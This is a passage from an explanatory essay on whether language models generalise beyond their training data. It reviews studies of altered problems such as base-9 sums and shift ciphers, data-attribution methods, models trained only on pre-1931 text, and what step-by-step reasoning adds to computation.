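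The evidence is stronger on robustness than on novelty, because parity and maze checking are textbook problems. Descriptions of them were surely in the training data of all four models, though perhaps not with these symbols. The study also left out reasoning models, which de Wynter expected to do better but to have some of the same trouble with unfamiliar distributions and harder tasks. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

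### How far, and in which respect

These results don't necessarily conflict, because "a new task" means different things in them. A small network can learn a linear rule whose slopes were missing from its training list, even if they come from a region that training left out. But a network trained on linear rules can't learn a quadratic rule, which has a new form.

In *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) proved an upper limit on a model's error that falls as the model trains on more tasks and more examples of each. If the test tasks come from a different distribution than the training tasks, the limit has an extra term that depends on the distance between the two distributions. This distance is roughly how far the training tasks would have to shift, on average, to become the test tasks. A model may do much better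 than the limit, as the networks of Goddard and colleagues did on the far side of the sphere.

A task on a new subject may still be close to what a model was trained on. Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, studied transformers that read part of a table and predict the missing values. They trained one from scratch on a single table of pixels from handwritten digits. With its weights frozen, it then predicted Californian house prices well from examples in its prompt. When they repeated the experiment with 88 training tables and 107 test tables, training on a table from the same field as the test table gave no advantage.

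One table was enough because it contained so many tasks. During training, the program repeatedly picked one column to predict and some of the others to predict it from. A table with 20 columns allows about 10 million such choices. When Shaheen and colleagues trained a network on only five of these choices, it did barely better than chance on new tables, but a network trained on tens of thousands did well. They suggest that the networks learn a general procedure of finding rows in the prompt that resemble the new one and combining their answers.

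Shaheen and colleagues argue that this contradicts the Bayesian account, because a family of tasks about handwritten digits doesn't include house prices. A defender of the account could reply that the true family was "tables in which similar rows have similar values", which includes both. But a defender could give that kind of reply after any success, just as critics could always suppose that a model had seen similar examples. The account is testable only if someone names the family before the test, as Goddard and colleagues and Wang and colleagues could with their small networks. And if the family includes all tables with that property, "recognising" a task in it includes working out, from the examples in the prompt, a relationship that was absent from the training data.

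## What do altered versions of familiar problems reveal?

27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and each place is worth nine times the one to its right. In both bases, you add the right-hand column, carry if necessary, and add the next column. In base 9, 7 + 2 makes nine, which is written 10, so you write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, which gives 100. A model that has memorised common sums, or that always carries at ten, will answer 89, which isn't a valid number in base 9 because it contains the digit 9.

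An altered problem is a familiar problem changed so that a memorised answer fails but the general method still works. Researchers give a model both versions and compare its scores. If the model relies on a general method, the scores should be similar, but if it relies on something specific to the familiar version, it should score much lower on the altered one. Floridi and colleagues predicted that models may fail on slightly changed versions of familiar puzzles, and this kind of test can prove them wrong.

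### Sums in unusual bases

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave four models of the time 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases. They also checked whether the models understood the change by asking which number comes next after a given one. In base 9, for example, 18 is followed by 20. The table shows the results for GPT-4, the strongest of the four, with an instruction to think step by step on the sums:

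| Base | Next number | Sums, no examples | Sums, 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 60% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90% | 39% | 88% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91% | 57% | 87% |
| 16 | 100% | 74% | 89% |

GPT-4 usually understood what base 9 was but got most of the sums wrong. When an early version of Claude answered without writing out steps, its accuracy fell from 99.8% in base 10 to 0.2% in base 9. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10. This is probably because programmers use bases 8 and 16, and they appear more often in text.

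The last column shows that sixteen worked examples raised GPT-4's score in base 9 from 39% to 88% with no change to its weights, so the lower score understated what the network could do. The weights may already have contained a general method of addition that the instruction alone didn't reliably bring out, or the model may have learned part of the method from its prompt.

Wu and colleagues also found lower scores on altered versions of other tasks. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 74% of short Python programs, but only 25% when the prompt said that lists were numbered from 1 instead of 0. It judged the legality of chess openings correctly 88% of the time, but only 54% after the knights and bishops swapped places (guessing would give 50%). On logic problems, its accuracy fell less, from 99% to 83%, when the premises contradicted common sense. The models that did best on the normal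 tasks usually did best on the altered ones, and most scores stayed above chance. Wu and colleagues concluded that a model can both reason and recite.

### Probable and improbable answers

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) therefore expected models to do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter.

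One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12, though neither is harder to undo. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

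GPT-4's accuracy depended on how plausible the correct answer was as English, as well as on the task. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was an improbable one. When it had to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones. Within each task, the rule stayed the same and only the plausibility of the answer changed.

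A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable, almost matching GPT-4's score on the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks had nearly closed. For example, it scored 100% at making acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% from the second letters. But when the researchers made a sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", it did better at alphabetical order than at the reverse.

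The model also wrote far more tokens before answering with second letters than with first letters, although it was almost always right in both cases. We would expect this if the model works out the rarer second-letter answers, and it also shows that those answers took more work.

A model can have a method for undoing the cipher and still score low on improbable answers. Suppose it decodes one letter at a time and gets each letter right 98% of the time. It will then get an entire 50-letter message right only 36% of the time. A preference for likely English would correct many slips in an ordinary sentence, but in a strange sentence it would replace correct letters with wrong ones. According to the technology news site The Decoder, researchers who tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 on shift ciphers found that the probability of the answer, memorisation and errors in the intermediate steps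 affected accuracy.

### School problems with new numbers

The altered test that critics cite most often may be the one by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*. They took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. Filling in each template 50 times gave 5,000 new problems that need the same steps as the originals. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. They tested 25 models, including these four:

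| Model | Original | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41% | 9% | 11% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79% | 42% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |

In one problem with an irrelevant statement, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190. Two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Putting eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt generally didn't help. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models try to reproduce steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

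Mirzadeh and colleagues' results for new names and numbers are weaker than they look. On 100 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 90% can easily score anywhere from 84% to 96% by chance. Ivanova and colleagues objected to the results on statistical grounds in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), and Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledged that the results would not be statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

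Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models, using statistics that allow for some questions being harder than others. Accuracy changed significantly for only 8 of the 20. The new problems also tended to contain larger numbers, and the harder arithmetic explained half of these changes. For five of the eight models, the effect was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for Python code instead of a written solution.

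The irrelevant statements caused much larger drops, which statistical noise can't explain. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a new version of that test, run in March 2026 on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their statements, so Opus wrote 945 new ones, which produced a similar drop. But many of these could reasonably have affected the answer, such as a remark that officials had later changed three of a player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 to be truly irrelevant, and on those the models lost no more than about two percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

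The test used the 2024 version of GPT-4o, so for that model the difference came from the questions, not from progress in AI. The new test has a weakness, because a language model chose which statements to keep and may have kept those that language models easily ignore. Ambiguity also doesn't explain every mistake on the original test. Small kiwis should still be counted as kiwis, and when another problem gave today's prices and mentioned that they had been 10% lower last year, o1-preview took 10% off today's prices. The models in the original test did make real mistakes, but the size of the drop in their scores was a poor measure of how often.

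### Easy questions, sixteen times over

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, which tests whether current models get easy questions right every time. It has 136 new questions and three variants of each, 544 in all. The variants change details such as names, word order or the layout of a picture, but keep the logic and difficulty the same. At least three of four people had to solve each original question without tools. Some questions involve following a rule or tracking an object, and others involve counting things in a picture, such as mugs with no steam rising from them.

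The researchers asked 18 models each question six times. On a single try, the best five were right 96% to 98% of the time. The same five averaged 86% on a stricter measure, the chance of getting all sixteen answers right, four for each of the four versions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this measure, at 92%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18, scored 69% on a single try and 19% on the stricter measure.

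Even with a small error rate, the chance of at least one mistake grows over sixteen tries, so one should not read too much into the difference between 97% and 86%. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, it would get all sixteen right only 70% of the time. It did so 92% of the time because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong.

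The errors don't fit very well with the idea that the models lack a method for solving these problems. When one of the 12 best models made errors in a group of four versions, it usually made them on just one version and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. The originals were about as hard as the variants. However, different models often failed the same version. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while there were very few errors on the other three versions.

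About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often a position, a direction or the number of objects. The best models were much more consistent on mathematics and rule-following, where GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98% for sixteen correct answers. Only 8% of the wrong answers, or under 1% of all answers, solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, which is the mistake altered problems are designed to catch. But most of the questions had no famous version, so this figure doesn't measure how often a model would make that mistake on a question that had one.

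Kelly and colleagues also limited their questions to those that at least one of a group of models from the first half of 2026 had gotten wrong at least once. The error rates are therefore higher than they would be on ordinary easy questions.

### People and unfamiliar content

People's reasoning also depends on content. In a classic experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. Participants must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is the vowel and the odd number, but most people choose wrongly. In a later version, each card has a person's drink on one side and their age on the other, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be old enough. Far more people correctly check the beer drinker and the underage person, although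 the logic is the same.

In *Language Models Show Human-like Content Effects on Reasoning* (2022), Dasgupta and colleagues found that language models, like people, reason better when a problem's content fits prior knowledge about the world. People also answer the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked. While choosing questions for their exam, Kelly and colleagues asked four people about a historical event that never happened, and three of them named a real treaty.

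A drop on unfamiliar content doesn't prove that a model has no general method. People also do worse on unfamiliar versions of Wason's card problem, yet they can learn to solve it and see why their first answer was wrong. Wu and colleagues suggest that people might do worse than usual under altered rules when hurried, but not necessarily when they have enough time to think and revise, though they didn't test this on people. This suggests that a fairer comparison would also give models time to work through the problem, which GPT-4 had little room to do in 2023 but reasoning models can do now.

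The drop in GPT-4's scores outside base 10 shows that how often a task appears in training affects how well a model does it. But the drop alone can't show whether the model has no method for base 9, an unreliable one, or a good one that it doesn't always use.

### When a high score is misleading

A high score on an altered problem must be interpreted just as carefully. About 24% of random two-digit sums in base 9 involve no carrying, and their answers look the same in base 10. For example, 21 + 34 is 55 in both. A model that added in base 10 would still get these right, so a good test leaves them out. Wu and colleagues also warn about shortcuts in their logic problems. If a test replaces "dogs" with "headphones" throughout a familiar argument, a model can change the word back and use a memorised answer.

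The alteration should also keep the difficulty the same, which is hard to do. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are longer on average. McCoy and colleagues therefore compared a common version of a task with a rare one of similar complexity, such as shift ciphers of 13 and 12. Asking a model for the next number in base 9, for example, can help show whether it failed to understand the new rule or failed to apply it.

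Contamination is the most difficult problem, because once altered questions are published, later models may train on them or on synthetic exercises much like them. Wu and colleagues published their problems, and Mirzadeh and colleagues published templates that can generate any number of variants. Kelly and colleagues released only 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private. Studies of people have the same difficulty. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked participants whether they had seen each reasoning puzzle before, to compare the errors of those who had with the errors of those who hadn't.

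A model that scores well after training on variants may still have learned a general method. The small networks that Raventós and colleagues studied did so because they trained on enough different linear rules, and a language model might learn to add in any base in much the same way. But training on variants doesn't always produce a general method. When Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a small model on 10,000 problems with one extra condition, it improved slightly on those but got worse on problems with two extra conditions.

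A model that does well at base-9 arithmetic after training on bases 8, 11 and 16 has a method that works beyond its training examples. If it was also trained on base 9, the same score is much weaker evidence of such a method. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to search the training data or use a model whose training text ends before the problem existed.

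## Can an answer be traced to the training data, or shown to be absent from it?

Most AI companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't look up where an answer came from. But the Allen Institute for AI publishes all the training data for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes about 4.5 seconds to compare an OLMo reply with all of this data, about 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

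### Searching for the same words

The tool is fast because its index is sorted like a dictionary. In effect, the index holds a copy of the training text starting from each token, with all the copies in alphabetical order. Any phrase in the training data comes at the start of at least one copy, so the program can look it up alphabetically instead of reading trillions of tokens.

OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches within a single sentence of a reply that appear word for word in the training data. Many of these are everyday phrases, so it multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply. Long stretches and rare words both lower the product.

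When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool found one of its lines, "I'm going on an adventure", in fan fiction about hobbits. OLMo also solved a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and one step of its solution was in the training data. That step calculates that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, which comes up in many problems, so the match doesn't mean that OLMo copied the solution.

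Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the output. The absence of a match doesn't prove originality either, because a model that copied a program and renamed its variables would look more original than it was. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a piece of code breaks OLMoTrace's matches into short fragments that many documents share. For passages of more than about 15 tokens, the true source then often fails to rank first.

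It also matters which part of a reply matches the training data. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced an OLMo model's answers to moral questions and found little word-for-word overlap with its training data. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in its decisions. The low share in decisions is weak evidence that they were original, because a decision is usually short and leaves little room for a match.

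### Estimating a document's effect

To find out whether a document mattered, researchers could remove it, train the model again and compare the two models. Doing this for millions of documents would be far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the result from the trained model alone:

influence of x on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

- θ is the list of the model's weights.
- f is the quantity of interest, here the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular answer. ∇f shows how f would respond to a small change in each weight.
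- L(x, θ) is the model's error in predicting the document x, and ∇L shows how that error would respond to a small change in each weight.
- H describes how sharply the error on all the training data curves as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, lets the weights move further in directions where the rest of the data resists less.

A positive score means that giving the document more emphasis in training would make the answer more probable.

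The simplest case is a model with a single weight. Suppose training minimizes the average of half the squared distance between the weight and each of the numbers 1, 2 and 6, so the weight settles on their average, 3. Let f be the weight itself. Then ∇f and H are both 1, and ∇L for the number 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, which gives an influence of 3. Each number is a third of the data, so the formula predicts that removing the 6 will lower the weight by a third of 3, from 3 to 2. The actual average of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The formula gets the direction right but the size wrong because it approximates a curved response with a straight line. In this example, the error would shrink if each number were a tiny part of the data.

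Applying the formula to a language model introduces other errors. For a model with 7 billion weights, H has about 5 × 10^19 entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Training also usually stops before the weights reach the minimum that the formula assumes.

### Facts and methods

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) used influence functions to score how much each document in a sample of pretraining data influenced two models' replies to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The sample contained 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, and the models, both from the AI company Cohere, had 7 billion and 35 billion weights. One factual question asked for the name and height of the world's tallest mountain. The reasoning questions included arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7 for the smaller model, simple equations for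 the larger one, and slopes of lines for both.

The researchers then looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents:

| Questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

For reasoning questions, the researchers also counted answers spread over several documents, such as one containing 7 − 4 = 3 and another containing 3 × 7 = 21. Such steps were often in the sample. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to steps in documents outside the top 500.

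The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed the method rather than the answer. For each of the 20 slope questions, the 100 documents that most influenced the larger model included code or mathematics for calculating a slope. One was a JavaScript function that computes (y2 − y1)/(x2 − x1). For the points (2, 3) and (5, 15), that formula gives 12/3 = 4, although neither point appears in it.

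A document that influenced the model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to the others, as we would expect if the document helped teach the method. Most factual questions didn't show this pattern. Most questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning didn't show it either, so similar wording can't be the main explanation.

These results suggest that for simple mathematics, the model learned a method in training and applied it to new numbers. In the content sense of "determined", this puts the model closer to the calculator than to the printed multiplication table. A critic can still point out that the method was in the data, and the experiment doesn't show a model working out a method for itself.

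Ruis and colleagues scored only a sample of the pretraining data, so they couldn't rule out that the models relied on rare documents outside it. They consider this unlikely, partly because the documents that ranked highly were so relevant. They also ignored the fine-tuning data and treated the attention mechanism as fixed, which is a serious omission because models rely heavily on attention to use their prompts. The formula estimates changes in the probability of a reply, which may not match changes in how often the model is right. However, in a separate check on a 7-billion-weight model, removing influential documents from the fine-tuning data lowered accuracy significantly more than removing random documents.

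### Training again without the influential text

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) used models with 86 million and 152 million weights, small enough to retrain many times. Half the training text came from the web. The other half was arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and code. When a training problem combined multiplication and addition, the multiplication always came first. The test problems reversed that order, for example by starting with 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3 to get 156.

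The larger model solved all 200 test problems, even though its training had left out every problem in that order. Models trained without the arithmetic solved none. To find out what the ability depended on, the researchers took a saved copy that could solve 17 of the 200 and continued training it. It ended up solving none when they removed the worked examples from the training text, but 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so some of the loss may have come from unfamiliar formatting.

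Estimates for individual pieces of text were much less reliable. Lee and colleagues used a related method that follows each piece's effect through training step by step. Over a full training run of the smaller model, the estimates predicted the results of retraining little better than chance, with correlations of about 0.2, even after the researchers corrected a numerical problem. Over stretches of 100 steps in the larger model, the correlations were at least 0.86. When the researchers changed the random seed or other training settings, the ranking of individual pieces was almost unrelated to the earlier one, although the patterns for whole formats recurred.

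So a claim that a model learned something from a particular document may be true of one training run and false of the next. This experiment didn't test the method Ruis and colleagues used, but their main conclusion is about kinds of documents, the level at which Lee and colleagues' results held up.

Influence functions can also find useful text that nobody would think to search for. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical patterns, including the one that requires "themselves" rather than "herself" in "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves." They trained five small models on sentences from Wikipedia. For each pattern, they used hand-written rules to set aside the sentences that contained it, then took the 60,000 most influential sentences from the rest.

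Retraining without those 60,000 sentences reduced accuracy on the pattern more than removing a similar random group did, by a median of about 12 percentage points. The influential sentences often shared part of the pattern's structure. A model can therefore get much of an ability from text that contains no example of it, and a search for examples would miss that text.

Researchers have started to apply the same approach to the network's internals. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces circuits to the training data that helped form them and checks the results by intervening in training.

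### A model from before computers

Researchers can train a model only on text written before an answer existed, instead of searching the data for that answer. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also built a "modern twin" with the same design and trained it on web pages, using the same amount of computation.

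Python dates from 1991, so talkie should have to learn any Python from its prompt. Levine and colleagues tested several pairs of models of increasing scale on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. One model in each pair was trained on old text and the other on web text. Each prompt included randomly chosen Python functions as examples. The models had 100 attempts at each problem, which counted as solved if any attempt was correct. This rule is generous, because a model that is right on only 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of solving the problem.

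Even so, the best models of either kind solved less than a third of the problems. The old-text models did far worse than the web-trained ones, though they improved slowly but steadily with more training computation. All their correct programs were either simple one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or slightly changed versions of an example in the prompt.

The most interesting success involved a shift cipher with a shift of five. The prompt contained the encoding function and asked for the decoding function. The encoder's main calculation is:

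`((ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a")`

Here `ord` gives a letter's code number, which is 97 for "a" and 121 for "y", and `% 26` takes the remainder after division by 26. For "y", the first part gives 121 + 5 − 97 = 29. The remainder is 3, and adding 97 gives 100, the code for "d", so the shift goes past "z" and continues from "a".

talkie's decoder was identical except that it had −5 instead of +5. For "d", it calculates 100 − 5 − 97 = −2. In Python, the remainder of −2 after division by 26 is 24, and 24 + 97 = 121, which is "y" again. In the language C, the remainder would be −2 and the same change would fail for the first five letters of the alphabet. talkie therefore didn't have to solve the problem of wrapping backwards, because Python's rule for remainders took care of it.

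Levine and colleagues write that this success "suggests an understanding of inverse functions". A model might also get the same result by copying the example and changing a sign. The calculation has three plus or minus signs, and only changing the first one produces a correct decoder. In 100 attempts, a model that changed one at random would almost certainly get it right at least once. Knowing how often talkie changed the right sign and how often it changed a wrong one would be more informative.

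The test shows that a model can pick up a little Python from its prompt, since the old text could hardly have supplied the notation. But the ideas may have come from that text, because people were writing about ciphers and arithmetic long before 1931.

The gap between talkie and its twin reflects more than the lack of code in talkie's training. Talkie's training text came from scans, which contain many errors. In controlled experiments, models trained on such scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised that to 70%. Old books may also contain less varied practice at following formal rules, and variety in training affected whether small networks could learn new tasks at all.

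### Checking for leaks

A date cutoff is only useful if it keeps later text out of the training data. Later text can get in when a library records the wrong date for a book, or when a modern editor adds an introduction to an old one. Despite its date cutoff, an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion weights could name Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936, and the 13-billion-weight version has some information about the Second World War and the United Nations.

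Later knowledge can also enter when developers train a model to hold conversations. Levine and colleagues used one current Claude model to judge talkie's replies and another to produce practice conversations with it. Willison (2026) pointed out in a blog post, also called *Introducing talkie*, that this makes the chat version less pure than the base model.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic check in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of text with a cutoff of 1913. They then ran two tests using 2,344 historical events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025.

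The first measures how improbable a description of each event is under the model, in bits per byte of text. TypewriterLM's average was 1.24 for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. Llama 3.1, a modern model, showed no comparable rise around those dates. This is good evidence that the cutoff had an effect, but a few later texts could have leaked into the training data without changing the average much.

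The second test asks the model about an event directly. Luo and colleagues kept 1,744 events that a modern model could answer correctly, and the same modern model judged the answers. Under the strict rule, the older model had to give the right year and correct details that were not in the question. The relaxed rule required only the details. The table shows the results for versions trained to follow instructions:

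| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The low scores on events after the cutoff may understate how many of those events leaked into the training data. TypewriterLM gave correct details for only a fifth of the earlier events, many of which must have been in its training data. If it recalled leaked events equally well, a score of 0.6% would mean that about 3% of later events had leaked. The true share could be higher, because leaked events probably appear in fewer documents and are harder to recall.

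Luo and colleagues traced some leaks to their sources. When they asked TypewriterLM what year the Republic of Czecho-Slovakia was founded, it answered 1918, five years after its cutoff. The likely source was a later volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882 and whose volumes all carried that date in the library's records. An earlier version of the model had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a congressional journal that began in 1789. The researchers could find these volumes only because they could search the training data.

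### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test that uses a date cutoff. Researchers would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI [artificial general intelligence]," Hassabis said, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. *The Einstein Test* (2025) had proposed a similar test, based on celebrated discoveries, in which success would be a sign of superintelligence.

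Much of what Einstein needed for general relativity was in print by 1911. He had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Mathematicians had described curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. No one had yet combined these into a theory with equations relating the curvature of space and time to matter and energy. A system would have to do far more than change a sign in an example to find that theory.

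Hassabis's test is whether a model trained only on text from before general relativity can derive the theory, and no model with a training cutoff date has done so. The model talkie can't be used for this test because its training text runs to 1930, after the theory was published. Levine and colleagues suggest testing it on later work instead, such as Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Luo and colleagues describe leak-free models as crucial for Hassabis's test but didn't attempt it with their own model, TypewriterLM.

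Another project produced a family of models with 3.29 billion weights. One of them, *GPT-1905*, was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text from just before Einstein's paper on special relativity, so it would have to discover that theory too. According to the description of a related model, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the developers plan to train on old physics texts and then use reinforcement learning for "discovery". The description also says they trained this stricter version because the training data for the standard GPT-1900 model included some text from after 1900.

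It would be easier to use a powerful modern model and keep it from recognising the discovery. But telling such a model to act as if it were living in an earlier year doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later ones, as *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out. Disguising the problem by changing the names can also lower the model's accuracy. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a model with 20 billion weights had to pick which of two proposals reinterpreted the existing theory in three episodes from the history of science and two invented ones. It was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% with the names changed, when guessing would give 50%.

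After the names were changed, the model did worse on every episode except relativity, which suggests that it had been relying on recognising the others. It still got relativity right every time, probably because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) made that episode recognisable.

### What a failure would mean

If one of the existing date-cutoff models failed to find general relativity, that would be very little evidence about whether fixed weights allow new reasoning. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 50 times as many weights as TypewriterLM and was trained on about 280 times as many tokens as TypewriterLM's collection contains. The basic version of TypewriterLM answered 43% of questions correctly on an easy multiple-choice test of school science, where guessing would give about 25%. A model at that level has little chance of finding general relativity, even if fixed weights do allow new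 reasoning.

A small model may also be unable to express what it has learned. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about texts from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the researchers measured the probabilities each model gave to possible answers, but they couldn't match commercial models when they had to write their own answers.

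The training text may also be inadequate for deriving general relativity, since talkie and TypewriterLM were both trained mainly or entirely on English and Einstein published the key papers in German. Failing to find the theory doesn't show that a model can't reason, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 failed to find it too.

If a much more capable model failed with the German papers in its training data and plenty of time to work, that would be stronger evidence that such models can't make this kind of leap beyond their training. It still wouldn't show that frozen weights were the cause. And there may not be enough old text to train such a model. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, compared with the 15.1 trillion used to pretrain the largest K2-Horizon model.

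Easier discoveries would make a better test for now, especially if researchers chose several of increasing difficulty and published every attempt. They would also have to keep hints out of the prompt. Asking what follows if gravity and acceleration are equivalent, for example, gives away one of Einstein's main ideas. Reinforcement learning can also leak hints if whoever scores the attempts knows the later theory.

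A success with no leaks or hints would be strong evidence against the determinism objection in both the content and range senses. Checking for leaks will matter more as the models improve, because a model that can derive a theory will probably also be better at recalling a single stray book in the training data that explains it.

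## Do step-by-step reasoning and reinforcement learning take a model beyond its training text?

Deriving a theory takes many steps, but many of the experiments described so far gave models little or no room to write them down. Current reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer. Developers have also used reinforcement learning to train these models on their own attempts, so the models learned partly from text they generated. Either the written reasoning or the reinforcement learning might take a model beyond its pretraining text.

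### What written steps add

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to choose each token. A 60-layer model that answers at once puts the question through 60 layers, however hard the question is. If the model first writes 1,000 tokens, each token becomes input for the next, so up to 60,000 layers of processing can build on one another with the same weights.

If a model is told which of five cups hides a ball and is given a long list of swaps, it can track the ball by writing down its position after each swap. Each step is easy because the new position depends only on the previous one and a single swap. To answer without writing down these steps, a model with 60 layers would have to work out the combined effect of all the swaps within those layers. For a long enough list, that is almost certainly impossible, whatever its weights.

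Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the number of written steps affects what a transformer can compute. In the table, n is the length of the input:

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, which excludes the five cups |
| About log n | Little more |
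| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do in one pass, including the five cups |
| About n² | Whether a route of one-way links connects two points in a network |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |

The limits in the first two rows depend partly on unproved conjectures that most computer scientists accept. The proofs for the other rows assume an idealised form of attention and slightly modified layers. They show that suitable weights exist, but training may not produce them, and a hard problem could need too many steps to be practical. Even so, the argument that a fixed network can do only a fixed amount of computation applies only to a single token, because each further token in a chain of thought adds computation.

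### Known steps in a new order

Extra computation is useful only if the model can do something worthwhile with it. The model could, for example, combine steps that appeared in training to carry out a task that was absent from it.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) analyses when this works. It starts from the Bayesian account of in-context learning, in which a task outside the support always has a probability of zero. But an agent, meaning a model that works through a task by acting on its own earlier results, can follow a plan that splits the task into subtasks, with each prompt asking for only one. If every subtask is inside the support, no step has a probability of zero.

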